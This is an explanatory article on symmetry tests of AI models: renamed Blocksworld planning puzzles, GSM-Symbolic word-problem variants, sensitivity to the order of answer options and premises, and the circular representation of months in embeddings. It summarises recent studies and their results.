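The part that fills the map could have failed to learn the symmetry. It has to convert a first-person picture into positions seen from above, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that a block's position on the map will move correctly when the block moves. Lillemark and colleagues trained a small network to read the block positions from the map, then compared the movement of those positions with the blocks' real movement. The average discrepancy fell from 6.96 map units before training to 0.22 afterwards. This is evidence that the model learned the symmetry, although the drifting map encouraged it to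 do so.

The walls of the 3D room allow another test. A tester could let a block hit a wall while the camera faces the other way, then check where the model puts it. The block should bounce back, whereas steady drift at one velocity would carry it through the wall.

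## What have symmetry tests found in language models?

Problems stated in words have symmetries too, but these act on names, order and numbers instead of positions in space. A tester can rename the objects, rearrange the statements or change the quantities, then check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

### Names, order and numbers

Renaming is an exact symmetry when a problem defines everything it uses. Suppose a puzzle states when the action "pick up" is allowed and what it changes. If the tester replaces "pick up" with "attack" throughout, every solution stays valid after the same replacement. A name carries information when the text leaves something out. For example, nobody can work out which month comes six months after "Blorp" if the text doesn't define "Blorp". Similarly, if a puzzle leaves out the rule that a full hand can't pick anything up, the reader has to know it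 already.

Independent statements, such as "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat", have exactly the same consequences in either order. Order matters in a story, because the number given away in "she gave half of them away" depends on whether that sentence comes before or after "she bought ten more". When the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, the letter of the right answer should move with its option, unless an option such as "both A and B" refers to others by position.

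Changing the numbers is a looser case. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, show a template about a cook who peels N₁ shrimps a minute and sautés N₂ shrimps in T minutes. The time to prepare a total of M shrimps is

M/N₁ + (M/N₂)T.

If one step handles 6 shrimps a minute and the next handles 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Doubling the shrimps to 180 doubles the answer, which is a true scaling symmetry. But if all four numbers change, the tester has to compute the new answer from the formula rather than derive it from the old one. The method stays the same, although the arithmetic may get harder.

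### Renaming in planning problems

In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange blocks into given stacks. It can't pick up a block that has another on top. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) disguised the puzzle by replacing its terms with either misleading words or random strings of letters and digits. In the misleading version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" might become "attack". According to *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 4.3 percent of 600 puzzles with misleading names and 2 percent with random ones.

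The gap was still wide in 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that the best conventional language model solved 62.6 percent of ordinary puzzles, but no conventional model reached 5 percent on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, one of a type that writes out a long series of steps before answering, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. When the names were random strings, it solved 37.3 percent, but the researchers had also changed the prompt format, so the names may not explain all of this further drop.

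Later reasoning models have closed most of the gap on much harder puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested systems on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They wrote the tasks in a formal language that states every rule, so renaming is an exact symmetry. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

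| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu passes by design, because its search doesn't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 percent of its solved tasks, but that figure combines losses and gains. With random strings as names, it solved seven fewer tasks about painting floor tiles and four more about transport. A stricter symmetry test would count every task whose outcome changed. The model also wrote much more reasoning for renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), so it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens.

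Even partial renaming can make a model perform worse. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually replaced the words that describe the state of the blocks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with no words replaced to 40.0 percent with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. The shortest solutions were the same throughout, so the difficulty of the puzzles can't explain the drop.

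The choice of new names matters too. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles, but between 5 and 47 percent of the renamed ones, depending on the names. It did worst when the new names suggested a different activity, such as gardening, or a pair of opposite actions, such as "open" and "close". The names' usual meanings apparently made it harder for the model to follow the rules in the prompt.

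### Passing by translation

A reasoning model can pass a renaming test by first translating the problem into familiar terms. When Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the action names in a Blocksworld puzzle with random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle in its written reasoning and matched each string to an ordinary action. It used about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other sets of names. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included some version of the disguised puzzle.

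One view is that this shows the model has learned a procedure, like the program that turns every noughts and crosses board into a standard orientation before looking up its value. If the model translates each problem correctly into the standard version, its answers will be consistent however it solves that version, even from memory. QwQ-32B's uneven results fit this view, since a model that reliably worked out the rules would do about equally well with any names.

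The case for a world model starts with the fact that random names give no hint of which disguised action matches which ordinary one, so to translate between them the model has to compare what each action requires and what it changes. Even when Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation in the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the disguised puzzles, compared with about a third of the ordinary ones.

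Models can also succeed without naming the original puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning regularly identified four of the eight renamed domains and never identified the other four. By Corrêa and colleagues' counts, its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore gave no visible advantage, although a model may recognise a puzzle without writing this down.

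Kharlapenko and colleagues found that as QwQ-32B reasoned about a renamed puzzle, its activations for the same action under different names became more alike. This similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over the different names and inserting the averages early in new attempts raised accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names. The averages helped more than activations from a single set of names, so the useful information wasn't tied to particular words. Random noise also helped in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the names' misleading meanings, but the real activations worked better than noise in later layers.

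The two views are compatible. The model from which QwQ-32B was trained showed similar changes when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, so it could already form these representations. Training for reasoning taught QwQ-32B to write the long text that produces them. The network and its written reasoning together can apply rules under new names, even if the network can't do so when it answers immediately. Similarly, chess engines' evaluations are more consistent with search than without it.

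A tester could distinguish memorised solutions from knowledge of the rules by renaming everything and also changing one rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the stacks. If the new rules allowed only a few blocks on the table, this routine would often fail. A model that had worked out the new rules would find a different plan, while one that merely recognised Blocksworld would propose illegal plans, much as language models have repeated the usual solutions to altered classic puzzles.

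### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that developers have long used to test language models. In 2025 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its questions into templates, generated 50 variants of each and called the result GSM-Symbolic. They reported that 25 language models consistently did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

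Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute this conclusion. A model's results on 50 variants of one question are not independent, because if the question is hard for the model, it will tend to fail many of them. Długosz and colleagues therefore allowed each template its own level of difficulty and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 older open models they retested showed a statistically significant change, even before any correction for the number of models tested.

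The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range didn't increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When they asked for a Python program instead of a worked solution, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. One small model, phi-2, still did worse on the variants when it solved them in words, but not when it wrote programs, so its mistakes seem to have been in the arithmetic, not the method.

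A hundred questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably, so a change that isn't significant can still be real. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a larger test, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) corrected the templates, translated them into 15 languages and tested recent open models. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 percentage points lower on the variants than on the original questions. In English the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so it may be zero. In Russian it was 5.5 points. More accurate models didn't have smaller drops.

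Enevoldsen and colleagues didn't score the leading closed models, but they used wrong answers from one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, to find templates that might be faulty. Some questions turned out to be ambiguous or incorrect, so an apparent failure on a changed word problem can come from the question itself.

Average drops can also hide the worst cases. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the names and numbers that were hardest for a model. Their program changed one item at a time and kept the versions for which the model's activations differed most from those on variants it had solved correctly. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B fell by 2.2 percent from its level on the original questions with random changes, and by 9.0 percent with the search. Llama-3.1-70B fell by only 2.3 percent even with the search. These are older models. The search can also favour numbers that make the arithmetic harder,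 so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to apply the same method.

### Changing the order

Most language models encode each word without using the words after it, so they have no built-in symmetry under reordering. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply when the question and answer options came before the passage instead of after it. Models could still recall the options, and five worked examples in the new order raised accuracy by only 3.1 percent, so neither forgetting nor an unfamiliar format seems to be the main cause.

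Tests of answer options need to separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its content. For questions with up to five options, *Maya a1* (2026) rotates the options until each has appeared once in every position, and counts how often the model's choice changes. One model trained mainly on English changed its choice on 19.7 percent of 605 English questions, and on 36.4 percent of questions in other languages, where its accuracy was close to chance.

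When a model is unsure between two options, their order can determine its answer, so an answer that changes when the options are reordered may reflect uncertainty rather than a general preference for a position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) separates the two by measuring how often the choice changes and how unevenly the model picks the answer letters on the questions where it does. Across 41 versions of language models and 12 benchmarks, the frequency of changes varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the unevenness varied with the models' preferences for particular letters.

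The order of the options still affects recent models' answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked eight models to choose labels for images, with the labels in three random orders. The ordinary language models gave the same answer in all three orders for only 55 to 57 percent of images. Open models with extra training in making choices did so for 66 to 80 percent. GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate when the labels were in the dataset's original order. It may have seen that order in training, or the order may suit its strong bias toward certain positions.

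The order of premises also affects how well models reason. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did best when the premises came in the order the reasoning needed them. According to *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises often prevents fallacies in language models, as it does in people. Because people show order effects too, failing an order test is weak evidence that a model has learned only surface correlations. A model can also pass an order test without processing every order identically. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models answered successfully while their internal representations still depended on the order.

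### Circles that come from word counts

Inside many language models, the activations for the 12 months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this apparent model of the yearly cycle to a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear near each other, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. January and March, for example, appear together about as often, relative to chance, as June and August.

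A word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, can arrange the seasons in a circle after training only on word counts. Training adjusts the lists so that the inner product of two words' lists matches the words' association, meaning how much more often than chance they appear together. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Placing winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1) reproduces all of these values, and these points lie on a circle in seasonal order.

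The same reasoning applies to the months. If the association depends only on the interval, moving every month forward by one leaves the table of associations unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that the embeddings then consist of waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. Because association falls smoothly as the interval grows, the yearly wave is the strongest. It gives month number x the coordinates

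(cos(2πx/12), sin(2πx/12)),

up to a common scale, and these trace a circle.

Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B matched these predictions well. Historical years lie on an open curve instead, because they don't repeat. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the associations between years no longer depend only on how far apart the years are.

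The months still formed a circle in the correct order after Karkada and colleagues removed the associations between months from the Wikipedia data, so the circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, each month's associations with them reveal its place in the year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

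A word embedding is a table of coordinates with no procedure for calculating dates, so a circle in a larger model is not evidence that the model calculates with the yearly cycle. The circle still reflects a fact about the world, since the text has this symmetry largely because the seasons recur.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses its circular representation of the months to calculate. To find the month six months after August, the model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February, rather than move halfway round the circle. The circle is present where the model processes "August", but the researchers couldn't reliably find one where it combines the two numbers. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later.

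Interventions support this explanation. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from the question about August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, sometimes answered 114, and never answered with a month. The same 28 units in one layer carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

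Because the calendar is cyclic, moving the starting month forward by one should move the answer forward by one, including from December to January. A model that computed the answer by moving around a circle of months would be equally accurate for every starting month. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82 percent of questions asking which month comes a given number of months after another, for intervals of up to 12 months. Most of its errors occurred when the answer fell in the following year. When it gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but failed to convert it to a month.
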